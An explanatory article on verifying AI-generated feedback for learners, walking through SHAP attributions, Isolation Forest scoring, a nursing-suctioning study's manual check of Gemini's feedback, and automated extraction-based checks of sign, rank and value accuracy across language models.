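# Checking AI-written feedback against recordings and model attributions before learners see it

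## How a performance becomes written feedback, and where errors enter

Automated feedback is commentary on a learner's work that software produces in place of a teacher. Early systems returned a mark or a stock comment. Some current ones produce a paragraph of prose in two stages. First, one model scores or classifies the performance. Then a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, turns the score and the numbers behind it into sentences addressed to the learner. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified XAI-LLM Approach for Endotracheal Suctioning Activity Recognition*, tried this on video of nursing students clearing a mannequin's airway with a suction catheter. Related systems comment on sport, programming and exam answers.

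A language model writes the feedback because the scoring model's numbers are hard to read. Explainable AI, the field that tries to account for the outputs of opaque models, has methods for listing how much each measurement moved a score. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that few lay readers know what to do with an entry such as +0.135. Prose solves that problem, but it can describe a movement that never happened or praise something that lost marks. Some developers therefore compare the text with the record of the performance and the scoring model's numbers before the learner reads it. A release gate is a rule that withholds the text until it passes such a check.

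### One message, step by step

In an invented case, a trainee practises chest compressions on a manikin in front of a single camera. A scoring model estimates a 0.80 probability that an examiner would fail the attempt. The trainee then reads: "Your elbows bent during the compressions, and this counted most against you. You also pushed too fast, at 135 a minute. Keep your arms straight and aim for 100 to 120."

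This is a written explanation, which a language model produces from the score and the numbers behind it. It contains at least six claims, or statements that a reader can separately judge true or false: that the elbows bent, that the bend weighed most in the score, that the rate was 135, that 135 is too fast, and that each of the two corrections would help. Any of these claims can be false, and the errors can start at different points.

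The recording is the source evidence of what the learner did. In other settings, that evidence may be program code, a transcript or a patient's notes. A single camera films from one position, so if the trainee's shoulder hides the far elbow, no later step can recover that elbow's angle. Submitted code has a similar gap, because it usually preserves only the final version, not the attempts that led to it.

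Software then turns the recording into features, the numbers that the scoring model takes as input. For video, this usually involves pose estimation, in which a program marks the joints in each frame. Further code then computes angles, speeds and positions over short windows of time. The program may confuse the left wrist with the right. When a joint is hidden, developers often interpolate a smooth path between its last visible position and the next one, but that path is a guess. Differences in timing can also cause errors. *BoT-Feedback* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares learners with experts in football, basketball and climbing, and first stretches or shortens one recording to match the other, because two people seldom reach the same phase of a movement at the same time. Without that alignment, a comparison could match the bottom of one chest compression with the top of another and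 show a large difference in arm angle where none exists.

The features go to the upstream model, which scores or classifies the performance before any text is written. Its result may be wrong, or it may be right about something narrower than the learner supposes. A model trained only on experts' movements, like the one in the suctioning study, measures how unusual a movement is, and an unusual movement can be harmless. Somebody must also choose the cut-off at which a probability becomes a verdict, and a low cut-off can lead to errors in the feedback. In the school data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a hypothetical rule sent students to remedial classes once their predicted probability of failing the year reached 0.10. For a third of the students in the sample, all three of the most influential features pointed towards passing. Two of the five language models then presented favourable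 facts as risks, writing that students without a single failed class had "faced challenges in the past". The false statement first appeared in the language model's output, but it resulted from a verdict that the listed numbers could not justify.

After the upstream model produces its score, a separate calculation divides the score among the features. Each feature's share is its attribution. Attributions have their own weaknesses, and explaining them requires the arithmetic below.

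The language model receives all this in a prompt, which typically contains the score, a table of features with their values and attributions, an explanation of what each feature means, and instructions about length and tone. Some developers also include the video. They often restrict the text to a few features, such as three in Van den Bulck and colleagues' work and four in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), so the feedback leaves out some features by design. Even if everything in the prompt is correct, the output can reverse the direction of a feature's effect, change a number or add something that is not in the prompt. A hallucination is a claim that the material in the prompt does not support. If the language model accurately copies a faulty elbow angle from the prompt, the error is not a hallucination under this definition, but it misleads the trainee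 just as much.

Then the trainee has to understand the message and act on it. The model in this example predicts failure, so a higher score is worse. "Your bent elbows raised your score" would be true of the model's output but would sound like praise. Developers also can't count on learners to catch earlier errors. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025) found that most participants struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, even with reading materials and internet access, and that the undetected errors harmed their learning.

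### What an attribution measures

An attribution is a number for how much one input feature moved the upstream model's output in one case. The most widely used kind is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The rule behind it comes from game theory. In 1953 Shapley worked out how to divide the joint winnings of a group of players among its members; here the features are the players and the model's output takes the place of the winnings. For a model with *d* features, the share of feature *i* is

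$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the size of that group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* count as present, so the term in brackets is what feature *i* adds when it joins the group. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is a weight equal to the probability that the members of *S*, and no others, come before *i* when the features arrive in random order. A SHAP value is thus the average of what a feature adds over every order of arrival.

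Suppose the compressions model uses only two features, elbow bend (A) and compression rate (B). With neither present, the output is the baseline, 0.30, which is roughly what the model would give an average trainee. With A alone it is 0.50, with B alone 0.40, and with both 0.80. The features can be added in two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order of arrival | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
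| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, meaning that the baseline plus the attributions equals the model's output. Both values are positive, so both features moved the model's output towards failure. A ranks first because its absolute value is larger.

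The 0.30 attributed to the elbows combines the 0.20 that the bend adds by itself with half of the 0.20 that arises only when both faults occur together. The formula assigns the other half to the rate, which adds 0.10 by itself. Setting the elbow feature back to its reference value while leaving the rate alone would lower the output from 0.80 to 0.40, a fall of 0.40. Telling a learner that straight arms will lower the risk by 0.30 would therefore misuse an accurate attribution, and a real examiner might not react as the model does. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and support causal claims only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

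The attributions also depend on the choice of reference. If a developer compared this trainee with people who also bend their elbows, the starting point would be 0.50, and the attributions would be zero for the elbows and 0.30 for the rate. The "main reason" would change even though the performance and the score stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar two-variable case and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

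Developers can also choose how the software treats a feature as absent. It can replace the feature with typical values or with values that are likely given the other features. The two methods give the same attributions only when the features are independent of one another, which measurements of a single moving body seldom are. Finally, the number of feature groups doubles with each extra feature, so exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about twenty features. Efficient exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. For many other models, the software estimates attributions by sampling, and sampling noise can change the order of features with similar attributions.

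### Grounded, faithful, correct

A message is grounded if the source evidence supports it. It is faithful if it agrees with the attributions, whether or not the upstream model is right. Whether its advice is correct depends on something outside both the evidence and the attributions, such as a clinical guideline or an instructor's judgement. Discussions of AI feedback often conflate these criteria, but a message can meet one and fail another. In the table, the video shows that the right elbow bends and that the rate is 135, while the attributions rank elbow bend first. For the last row only, we assume that the pose software has confused left and right, so the feature table lists the bend under the left elbow.

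| Message | Grounded | Faithful | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You pushed at 135 a minute, which counted most against you. Slow down to between 100 and 120." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Your elbow bent, which counted most against you. Push faster to make up for it." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Your left elbow bent, which counted most against you. Straighten your left arm." | No | Yes | No |

The technical literature uses "faithful" in two ways. Sarpong and Commey call an attribution faithful if its numbers reflect what the model does. He and Martens call text faithful if it matches the numbers, and they state that this assumes the numbers are themselves faithful to the model. Here the word always describes the text. Checking the text against the numbers doesn't test whether the numbers reflect the model or whether the model is right. In *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in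 surgery, Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) observe that a perfectly transparent model with poor validation is explainable without being trustworthy. Feedback that faithfully describes such a model will repeat its errors.

*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) instead classifies hallucinated feedback by whether it conflicts with the student's work or the assignment, with itself, or with outside facts. A conflict with the student's work is a failure of grounding, and a conflict with outside facts will often make the advice incorrect. The scheme does not cover faithfulness, which arises only when a separate model has done the scoring.

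### Six kinds of error

An *invented observation* is a report of something that the performance did not contain. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example from a statistics exam, in which the question was about ownership of dogs and cats but the feedback mentioned birds and fishes. The category also includes feedback that assigns a movement to the wrong limb or says it went up when it went down. Another example is a chatbot marking a correct answer as wrong, which *EduWild* (2026), a study of teaching chatbots, calls a "false error".

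A *wrong sign, rank or value* is a mismatch with the table in the prompt. "Your bent elbows worked in your favour" has the wrong sign, meaning the wrong direction of influence on the score. Naming the compression rate as the main problem gets the rank wrong, and giving it as 153 instead of 135 gets the value wrong. *How good is my story?* (2024) developed automatic checks for these mismatches. Feedback that says a hand went down when it went up contains an invented observation, not a wrong sign.

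In a *wrong moment or procedure step* error, the event happened, but the feedback assigns it to the wrong time or step. This can matter a good deal in clinical work, since touching a bedside table is harmless before a nurse puts on sterile gloves but a serious fault afterwards.

An *unsupported cause or consequence* is a stated reason or result that nobody measured, such as a claim that the trainee was nervous or that the posture will lead to injury. Phan and colleagues give an example that links a student's low hand position to possible arm fatigue, but they report no measurement of fatigue. The story-like format encourages such claims. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe the texts they study as story-like explanations with cause-and-effect relationships, but a table of attributions contains very little information about causes or effects, so the language model has to supply the links.

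An *omission* is a failure to mention a serious fault or one of the features that weighed most in the score. Other gaps don't count, because every short message leaves out most of what happened. Omissions may well outnumber inventions. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) coded 1,170 responses from an AI tutor that watched children's screens during programming lessons. The tutor missed an existing error in 371 responses and diagnosed a nonexistent one in 48. These proportions may not carry over, because that tutor answered live and had no scoring model behind it. Omissions are also hard to check because there is no sentence to test, so the checker needs a separate list of what the message should contain.

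The remaining kind of error is *accurate observation with bad advice*. "You pushed at 135 a minute; slow down to 80" correctly describes the video, but following the advice would make the compressions worse, since resuscitation guidelines recommend 100 to 120. Checking the feedback against the video or the attributions will not expose this error.

A single sentence can contain more than one of these errors. He and Martens illustrate their method with a text about a school student that gets one feature's value wrong, reverses the influence of another, and swaps two features in the ranking of importance.

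### Why the prose gives no warning

People who are unsure of the facts often write vaguely or contradict themselves, and readers learn to treat this as a warning. Language models mostly don't give this warning, because their training rewards linguistic coherence, as *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) notes, which is separate from factual accuracy. A model can write "counted against you" as fluently as "counted in your favour", whichever is true. This is why He and Martens evaluate coherence and faithfulness with separate components, as a text can have either one without the other.

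The errors also tend to sound reasonable. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement a "plausible falsehood" if it makes sense on its face but contradicts the attributions. In 86% of the sign errors they found, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision, which is what a reader who has just learned of that decision would expect. In *MotionHalluc*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) found something similar with movement. They showed five models a pair of exercise videos with a correction that fitted, then swapped the videos so that it no longer did. All five still accepted the correction more often than not. An instructor who screens messages by asking whether they sound sensible will miss many of these errors.

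In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators recognised fewer errors as plausibility and fluency rose. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that a confident tone lowered detection and that omissions were the hardest errors to find. According to the statistics-exam study, a stray bird or fish wastes some of the student's time and irritates them, but a convincing wrong explanation is likely to do more harm in the long run because it gives the student no reason to stop.

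## A manual check against video and SHAP values in nurse training

Readers can't tell from fluent prose alone whether feedback is correct, so someone has to compare it with another source. In the suctioning study, published in January 2026, Phan and colleagues compared the feedback by hand with both the video and the SHAP values, a procedure they call Qualitative Alignment Verification. The errors it can catch depend on how their system turns a student's movements into written feedback.

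### From a student's body to a table of numbers

Endotracheal suctioning is an invasive procedure that clears mucus from a patient's artificial airway. People often learn or perform it with little supervision. Ten nurses with more than three years of suctioning experience and twelve nursing students each performed it twice on a mannequin simulator, producing 44 recordings. According to *Data Description*, the dataset's public page, the camera faced the nurse from across the mannequin and captured only parts of the body.

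Pose software marked 17 points on the body in each video frame, at 30 frames a second. The points include the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips, but not the fingers or the catheter. Feedback about a student's grip, or about how deep the catheter went, would therefore not be based on any measurement.

The researchers then summarised the points over three-second windows of 90 frames. They used TSFEL, a software library that computes more than 65 features from a series of measurements, including ordinary statistics and descriptions of frequencies and fractal properties. Applying all of them to the horizontal and vertical positions of 17 points would give over 2,200 numbers per window. Few of those correspond to anything an instructor would say about posture, so the language model has to translate them into words for movement, and it can mistranslate them even when they are correct.

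### How an Isolation Forest scores unusualness

The upstream model is an Isolation Forest, which Phan and colleagues trained on the nurses' recordings alone. It scores a case by how easily random cuts separate it from the others. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the steps. The software draws a random sample of cases, picks one feature at random, and picks a random cutting point between the lowest and highest values of that feature. Cases below the cut go down one branch and cases above it down another. The software repeats this on each branch until every case stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. It builds many such trees and averages the number of cuts that each case needed. An unusual case needs few cuts, because it has few neighbours. The score is

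$$s(x,\psi)=2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(\psi)},\qquad c(\psi)=2H_{\psi-1}-\frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

Here *E*[*h*(*x*)] is the average number of cuts for case *x*, *ψ* is the number of cases in each sample, and *H*<sub>*m*</sub> is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. The term *c*(*ψ*) corrects for sample size. Scores near 1 indicate unusual cases.

Suppose that the only feature is the height of the hand above the mattress, and that four recordings give 10, 28, 30 and 32 cm. The first cut falls somewhere between 10 and 32. In 18 cases out of 22 it lands in the gap between 10 and 28 and isolates the lowest hand at once. For a single feature, Szalai and Horváth give an exact formula for the average over infinitely many trees, each grown on all the cases without a depth limit. It produces these values:

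| Hand height | Average number of cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| 28 cm | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 30 cm | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| 32 cm | 2.32 | 0.48 |

In this example the training data included the low hand, but in the suctioning study it did not include the students. If the forest learns only from nurses at 28, 30 and 32 cm, every cut falls between 28 and 32. A student's hand at 10 cm or 27 cm then always lands on the same branch as the nurse at 28 cm and gets that nurse's score, 0.54. On a single feature, the forest therefore gives the same score to a hand slightly outside the nurses' range and one far outside it.

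Ulrich, Krňávek and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* and illustrate it with a two-feature example. They built a tree from two clusters of points, then added a new point that belonged to neither but shared its horizontal position with one and its vertical position with the other. The new point took five cuts to isolate, while one of the training points took only two, so the tree rated the new point as the more ordinary of the two. Ulrich and colleagues propose cutting a fixed range at its midpoint instead, which isolated the same new point after two cuts in their example.

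An Isolation Forest trained this way can still flag a student who differs from the nurses on many features at once, but it may score a real fault as ordinary, and the feedback will then omit it. The SHAP values can miss the same fault because they divide up the same score. Identical SHAP values could also lead to either "your hand was slightly low" or "your hand was far too low", and only the measured height would show which is true.

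*Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) points out that the score alone does not show which features made a case unusual. Phan and colleagues used SHAP values to divide the score among the features. In the formula above, a high score means a case is unusual, whereas scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, a standard implementation, gives unusual cases low scores. A positive attribution therefore counts against the student under the first convention and in the student's favour under the second, and anyone who reads the plot using the wrong convention will get the direction of every feature's effect backwards. Hand height can be misread in a similar way, because image software usually measures vertical position from the top of the frame, which gives a lower hand a larger number.

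### Turning the plot into advice

Phan and colleagues gave the SHAP plot and a short prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images and video. They told Gemini to "cheer up the student" if the upstream model had classified the performance as a nurse's. If the model had classified it as a student's, Gemini was to explain why, name something the student did well and suggest improvements, all in plain language. They also told Gemini not to name any features.

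That last instruction makes the text easier to read but harder to check. A reviewer who sees "keep your body steadier" must work out which of many measurements the phrase refers to before comparing it with the plot.

The prompt also describes the upstream model as recognising students (label 0) and nurses (label 1). An Isolation Forest trained only on nurses has no information about how students move. It can estimate how much a performance differs from the nurses' performances, but a nurse with an odd posture could get the same result as a student. The score therefore doesn't support feedback that tells the reader "the model identified this as a student's performance".

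### Qualitative Alignment Verification

The researchers checked Gemini's text against the raw footage to see whether the movements it described had occurred, and against the SHAP values to see whether it matched what had influenced the score. The first comparison tests whether the text is grounded, and the second whether it is faithful.

The video and the SHAP values can each catch errors the other misses. The video can expose a left-right mix-up that the SHAP values repeat, and the SHAP values can show that a real movement had no effect on the score. Using the raw video was a good choice because the extracted body points would have carried over any mistakes by the pose software.

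Phan and colleagues present the procedure as a way to evaluate the feedback. They do not describe using it to decide which messages learners see, and they give no rule for a message that passes one comparison and fails the other. They also leave unclear how much of the checking people did. The evaluation section describes a manual comparison, but according to the example's caption, the language model verified its text against the footage. Both may have happened, although a model's check of its own text is a weaker safeguard because the model may misread the same frames twice.

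If the system can find inconsistencies that human instructors may not immediately notice, as the researchers argue, people may also struggle to confirm them by eye. Knowing where to look will help with something as visible as a lowered hand, but it may not be enough for the small wrist and shoulder adjustments that Phan and colleagues describe in the nurses' performances. Reading the feedback first could also lead reviewers to think they see what it describes. They could guard against this by writing down what they see before they read it.

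### Student S04, claim by claim

The paper's worked example is a student coded S04. Phan and colleagues make four claims about S04: the student's body moved noticeably from side to side, the student's hand was consistently low, the low hand could tire the arm, and this fatigue could weaken performance over long activities.

| Claim | Can the footage support it? | Can the SHAP values support it? |
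|---|---|---|
| The body moved sideways | Yes | Yes, as an influence on the score |
| The hand was consistently low | Yes | Yes, as an influence on the score |
| The low hand could tire the arm | No | No |
| Tiredness could weaken later performance | No | No |

A camera facing the student is well placed to show sideways movement. But "noticeably" implies a comparison, because nurses also turn between the supplies and the patient. A reviewer would need to watch nurses at the same step to judge whether S04 moved more than they did. To confirm "consistently", the reviewer has to watch the whole step, not just one frame with a low hand, and know which hand the sentence is about.

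Watching the video can't settle the claim about fatigue, which the researchers did not measure. One suctioning cycle in the paper's examples ends at 2 minutes 8 seconds, which is too short to count as prolonged activity. The direction of the effect is not obvious either, since holding an arm higher usually takes more effort. To test the claim, researchers would need something like muscle measurements or much longer sessions, and SHAP values can't replace those.

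Because the observation and the warning come in a single sentence, a reviewer who finds the low hand in the video may approve both, even though nobody can check the warning. Judging each claim separately avoids this, and deleting the warning would still leave the student with a usable observation. Even then, the check would establish only that S04 moved differently from the nurses, which is not necessarily a fault.

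Outside researchers can't fully repeat the check from the public data. S04 belongs to the dataset's test group, for which the organisers released the body points but not the video.

### Close alignment, but no count

Phan and colleagues report that the explanations aligned closely with the visual evidence. They believe this consistency makes the system easier to interpret and builds trust. They also write that the check "ensures" factually consistent feedback.

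The paper does not give the numbers to support that last statement. Its appendix has a comparison with earlier recognition systems, the full prompts and a note on reproducibility. Neither the appendix nor the results section gives the number of messages checked, the number of reviewers, how often they agreed or any error rate.

The number of messages checked matters even if the researchers found no errors. If they had checked one message for each of the twelve test recordings and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. With 44 error-free messages, the limit would be about 7%. Both calculations assume that the messages are independent and that reviewers miss no errors.

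The researchers call the feedback component a proof of concept and name the lack of a user study as a key limitation. Without such a study, the statement about trust is also untested. The study is best read as a sensible design for a check, with one example of its use, and it does not show how often the system's feedback is true.

### How a mislabelled step misplaces feedback

Most of the paper's measurements concern a separate task, recognising which step a person is performing. Gemini received the video and had to produce a timed log using labels for eight steps, from catheter preparation to listening to the chest, and a ninth label for everything else. It reached an average accuracy of 78.73% and an F1 score of 62.94% when the prompt described the procedure, and 72.65% and 59.56% when it did not. The baseline system, from *Nurses' Skill Assessment in Endotracheal Suctioning Using Video-based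 Activity Recognition* (Ngo, Colley and colleagues, 2024), reached 53.83% and 46%. Phan and colleagues describe an advantage for Gemini across all participants, but in one of student S06's recordings the baseline scored 84% and Gemini 71.6%.

Accuracy here is roughly the share of time with the right label. The F1 score combines two proportions for each step: how much of the time labelled as that step belongs to it, and how much of the step's actual duration the log captures. The researchers average the F1 scores over the labels, so short steps count as much as long ones. Suppose a two-minute log is perfect except that it places a three-second glove disposal three seconds late. Six seconds have the wrong label, so accuracy is 95%. The F1 score for glove disposal is zero, which alone takes 11 points off the average of nine labels. The gap between 78.73% accuracy and 62.94% average F1 suggests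 that Gemini did worse on some of the shorter steps.

S04's two recordings were labelled with 76.59% and 78.63% accuracy, close to the average, so more than a fifth of the time had the wrong label. Feedback based on such a log can attach a true observation to the wrong step. Suppose that a student's hand drops while refitting the airway, but the log labels those seconds as suctioning. The feedback would then be to raise the hand during suctioning. A reviewer who checks only whether the hand dropped will find that it did, and the SHAP values will show that hand height mattered. The feedback passes both checks, and the student practises the wrong part of the procedure. To catch this error, the reviewer must also check when the hand dropped and what the student was doing then.

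Labels matter even more if the system scores the steps themselves. Ngo and colleagues assess skill from the order of the steps, the duration of suctioning and the smoothness of the movement. Judged against a professional nurse's evaluation, their method correctly identified people who forgot to remove protective equipment before listening to the chest. A single wrong label could cause the system to miss that mistake or report one that didn't happen.

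Time formats can also cause such errors. Phan and colleagues warn that Gemini sometimes converts times wrongly, reading 1:23 as 123 seconds instead of 83. In their example cycle, 83 seconds falls in the clean-up, just before the glove comes off, while at 123 seconds the person is listening to the patient's chest.

### Justifications that could come from the prompt

The paper also prints Gemini's reasons for its labels, which raise a different problem when used as evidence. For suctioning, the prompt with the procedure description defined the phase as starting immediately after airway removal and ending when the catheter moves away from the patient's space. Gemini justified its label by saying that the phase "begins immediately after airway removal" and concludes when the catheter leaves "the patient's space", which a language model could have written from the prompt without the video.

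Of the eight justifications printed for this prompt, four give no times and closely follow the prompt's definitions. The other four include times, such as 0:41 for when the hands reach the mannequin's head. The prompt contained no times, so Gemini must have taken them from the video or made them up, and a reviewer can check the video to find out which. Gemini's output for the second prompt also includes some details missing from that prompt's definitions, such as a left hand detaching the tube. That claim is also worth checking, because the researchers had warned in the prompt that the patient's body might hide this action.

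Phan and colleagues read the justifications more favourably. They argue that Gemini combined what was visible with knowledge of the procedure, much as a person's expectations shape what they notice. Suctioning is hard to see directly, so the model located its start from the end of airway removal, which is easier to recognise. This strategy is reasonable, and the higher average accuracy gives it some support. However, the comparison between prompts does not isolate the effect of procedural knowledge, because the better prompt also defined when each step starts and ends, in terms chosen to match the experts' timing, and the other prompt still contained some rules about order. The improvement may have come partly from the timing definitions.

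Other studies give reasons for caution about the text itself. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. *What Happens When* (2025) gave Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and a Gemini model instructional videos with the events shuffled and asked them to put the events in order. All three scored above 78% on a measure of how often they favoured the plausible order over the one shown. Gemini 2.5 Pro may do better than those models, but Phan and colleagues report no test that would show it.

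*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable test. The researchers keep a procedural prompt fixed and replace the video with reordered clips, black frames or unrelated footage. A model that still gives the usual order of steps is relying on the text. For suctioning, the same test would show which justifications the model still gives when the video shows no nurse.

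Gemini's recognition errors suggest that it may rely partly on the order of the steps. It often confused the clean-up with the steps that follow, and Phan and colleagues suggest this happened because people sometimes skip repositioning the patient, which breaks the expected sequence. In their prompt, they called the sequence "unbreakable" and told Gemini to log all of it twice, although they also noted that some late steps might be missing. Skipped steps are among the main things that training feedback should catch, but if Gemini fills them in from the usual order, the student may never hear about them.

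## Checking an explanation against attribution values

Phan and colleagues compared Gemini's text with the SHAP values by hand, which is too slow for a system that writes a message after every practice attempt. Software can do this half of the check, because the attributions are already in a table and only the message needs converting to the same format. This tests only whether the message is faithful to the attributions, so a message that identifies the wrong elbow can still pass if the attributions do too.

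### Extract first, then compare

A second language model, the extractor, receives the message and a list of feature names with short descriptions. For each feature the message mentions, it fills in a form with the feature's rank by importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the score) and its value. If the message doesn't include a value, the extractor leaves that entry empty. Ordinary code then compares the form with the attribution table and calculates the share of entries that match.

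The extractor has no access to the attribution table. If it did, it could copy the right answers into the form regardless of what the message said. The comparison doesn't need a language model, since the code only tests whether two entries are equal.

The code computes accuracy separately for ranks, signs and values, with the same formula each time:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,\,x_j^*)}{n-n_\varnothing}$$

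Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the extracted entry for feature *j*, and *x<sub>j</sub>*\* is the entry in the attribution table. *δ* is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. *n* is the number of features on the form, and *n*<sub>∅</sub> is the number with an empty entry. The formula divides the number of correct entries by the number that the extractor could fill in.

In an invented suctioning case, the upstream model uses three features and gives a higher score the more a student differs from experienced nurses. A positive attribution therefore counts against the student. The student receives this message: "Your side-to-side movement counted most against you. Next came your suction time of 13 seconds. Your hand height of 24 cm also counted slightly against you."

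| Feature | Attribution | Rank (table / message) | Sign (table / message) | Value (table / message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction time | +0.21 | 1 / 2 | + / + | 18 s / 13 s |
| Sideways movement | +0.12 | 2 / 1 | + / + | 14 cm / empty |
| Hand height | −0.05 | 3 / 3 | − / + | 24 cm / 24 cm |

The message swaps the first two features, reverses the effect of hand height and gets the suction time wrong. Rank accuracy is 1/3 and sign accuracy is 2/3. Value accuracy is 1/2 because only two values could be checked. The wrong suction time could matter most to the student, since common guidance limits a suction pass to about 15 seconds, so 18 seconds is too long and 13 is fine.

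One swap produced two rank errors, a double count that He and Martens also point out. The formula doesn't account for how far apart the attributions are, either. If they had been 0.121 and 0.120, their order would have meant almost nothing, but the penalty would have been the same.

Developers must tell both language models what a positive sign means, or the check will report errors that come only from a difference in convention. They must also decide how to score missing values. He and Martens count them as correct, which would raise the value accuracy in this example from 1/2 to 2/3. Accuracies from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

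### Two approaches from December 2024

The method comes from *How good is my story?*, which Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens published in December 2024. Until then, researchers had mostly asked readers which texts they preferred, or looked for errors by hand. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wanted a check that could run automatically on every text. They took the idea of scoring ranks and signs from research on how often explanation methods disagree about the same prediction.

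Researchers had four language models explain predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' results. Each text covered the four most influential features, and GPT-4o was the extractor. To test whether the check caught errors, they shuffled the attributions among the features before giving the table to the writing model, then compared the resulting texts with the true table. The check flagged all 60 texts. The researchers also wrote 60 texts themselves, and the check flagged eight. Seven of the eight contained a real mistake or an ambiguous phrase, and the other was a false alarm.

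This test was easy because moving any attribution to another feature changes at least two ranks, and the check needed to find only one mismatch to succeed. The result is weaker evidence about how often the extractor would miss one reversed sign in an otherwise correct message.

In the human-written texts, people ranked the features more accurately than any of the models did but copied the values less accurately. The models' sign accuracy ranged from 77% to 92% with a short prompt, and from 96% to 99% with a longer one that told them to pay attention to rank and sign.

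Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) published a different approach in *Explingo* in the same month. They gave GPT-4o the SHAP explanation and the finished text, and asked it to grade the whole text as accurate (1) or inaccurate (0). This requires no form and no matching code. But the first version of the grader regularly missed errors in direction when the text gave the right values, and it graded accurate texts as inaccurate for leaving out some values. The researchers added instructions about both problems and asked the model to reason step by step.

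The final grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 texts and caught 15 of the 16 faulty ones. But the researchers had adjusted the prompt using the same 50 texts, so agreement on new texts was probably lower. Later results also suggest this. The grader gave zero for accuracy to every text in one set about malicious PDF files, possibly because the texts used words like "larger" and the grader had no typical file size for comparison. It also rejected a text that correctly reported that a lack of odour and broad gills had raised a mushroom's predicted risk of being poisonous. Zytek and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the grader cautious. The grader may also have made the error it was meant to detect, by judging the sentence against general information about mushrooms.

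More recent graders can have the same weakness. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of why rule-based systems, such as benefit eligibility checks, had refused a request. Three language models each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5. The ratings barely separated explanations that named a rule behind the refusal from those that did not, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the three models scored 0.97 against the exact answer when asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. These explanations involved rules instead of SHAP values, but the result suggests that a grader does better with a specific question than with a general one about correctness.

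Extraction consists entirely of specific questions, and it also shows which feature is wrong and how, whereas after a grade of 0 the developer still has to find the error. However, the two 2024 studies tested their methods on different texts, so their detection rates don't show which method catches more errors.

### Five language models in 2026

Van den Bulck and colleagues made the most detailed of these comparisons in November 2026, using the extraction method. They trained a scoring model on each of four datasets, covering credit applicants, employees, secondary-school students and law school applicants. They selected 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan or mandatory remedial classes. Five language models then explained each decision using its three most influential features. The table shows the language models' accuracy in percent,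 averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows sign accuracy for the student data.

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, student data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 88.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 |

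All five models copied values fairly well. They differed much more on signs, where accuracy ranged from 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. These rates are per feature, and each text discusses three. If the errors were independent, about one text in 24 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would contain a reversed sign, compared with nearly two in three from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so its results do not show what current models can do, but they matter to anyone who still uses a small model to save money or keep data in-house. Ministral 14B, which an institution can run on its own computers, was the second-worst on signs.

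Most sign errors (86%) presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The small models did this with more than half of the favourable features they described, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Most rank errors were harmless by comparison, since 82% only put the correct three features in the wrong order.

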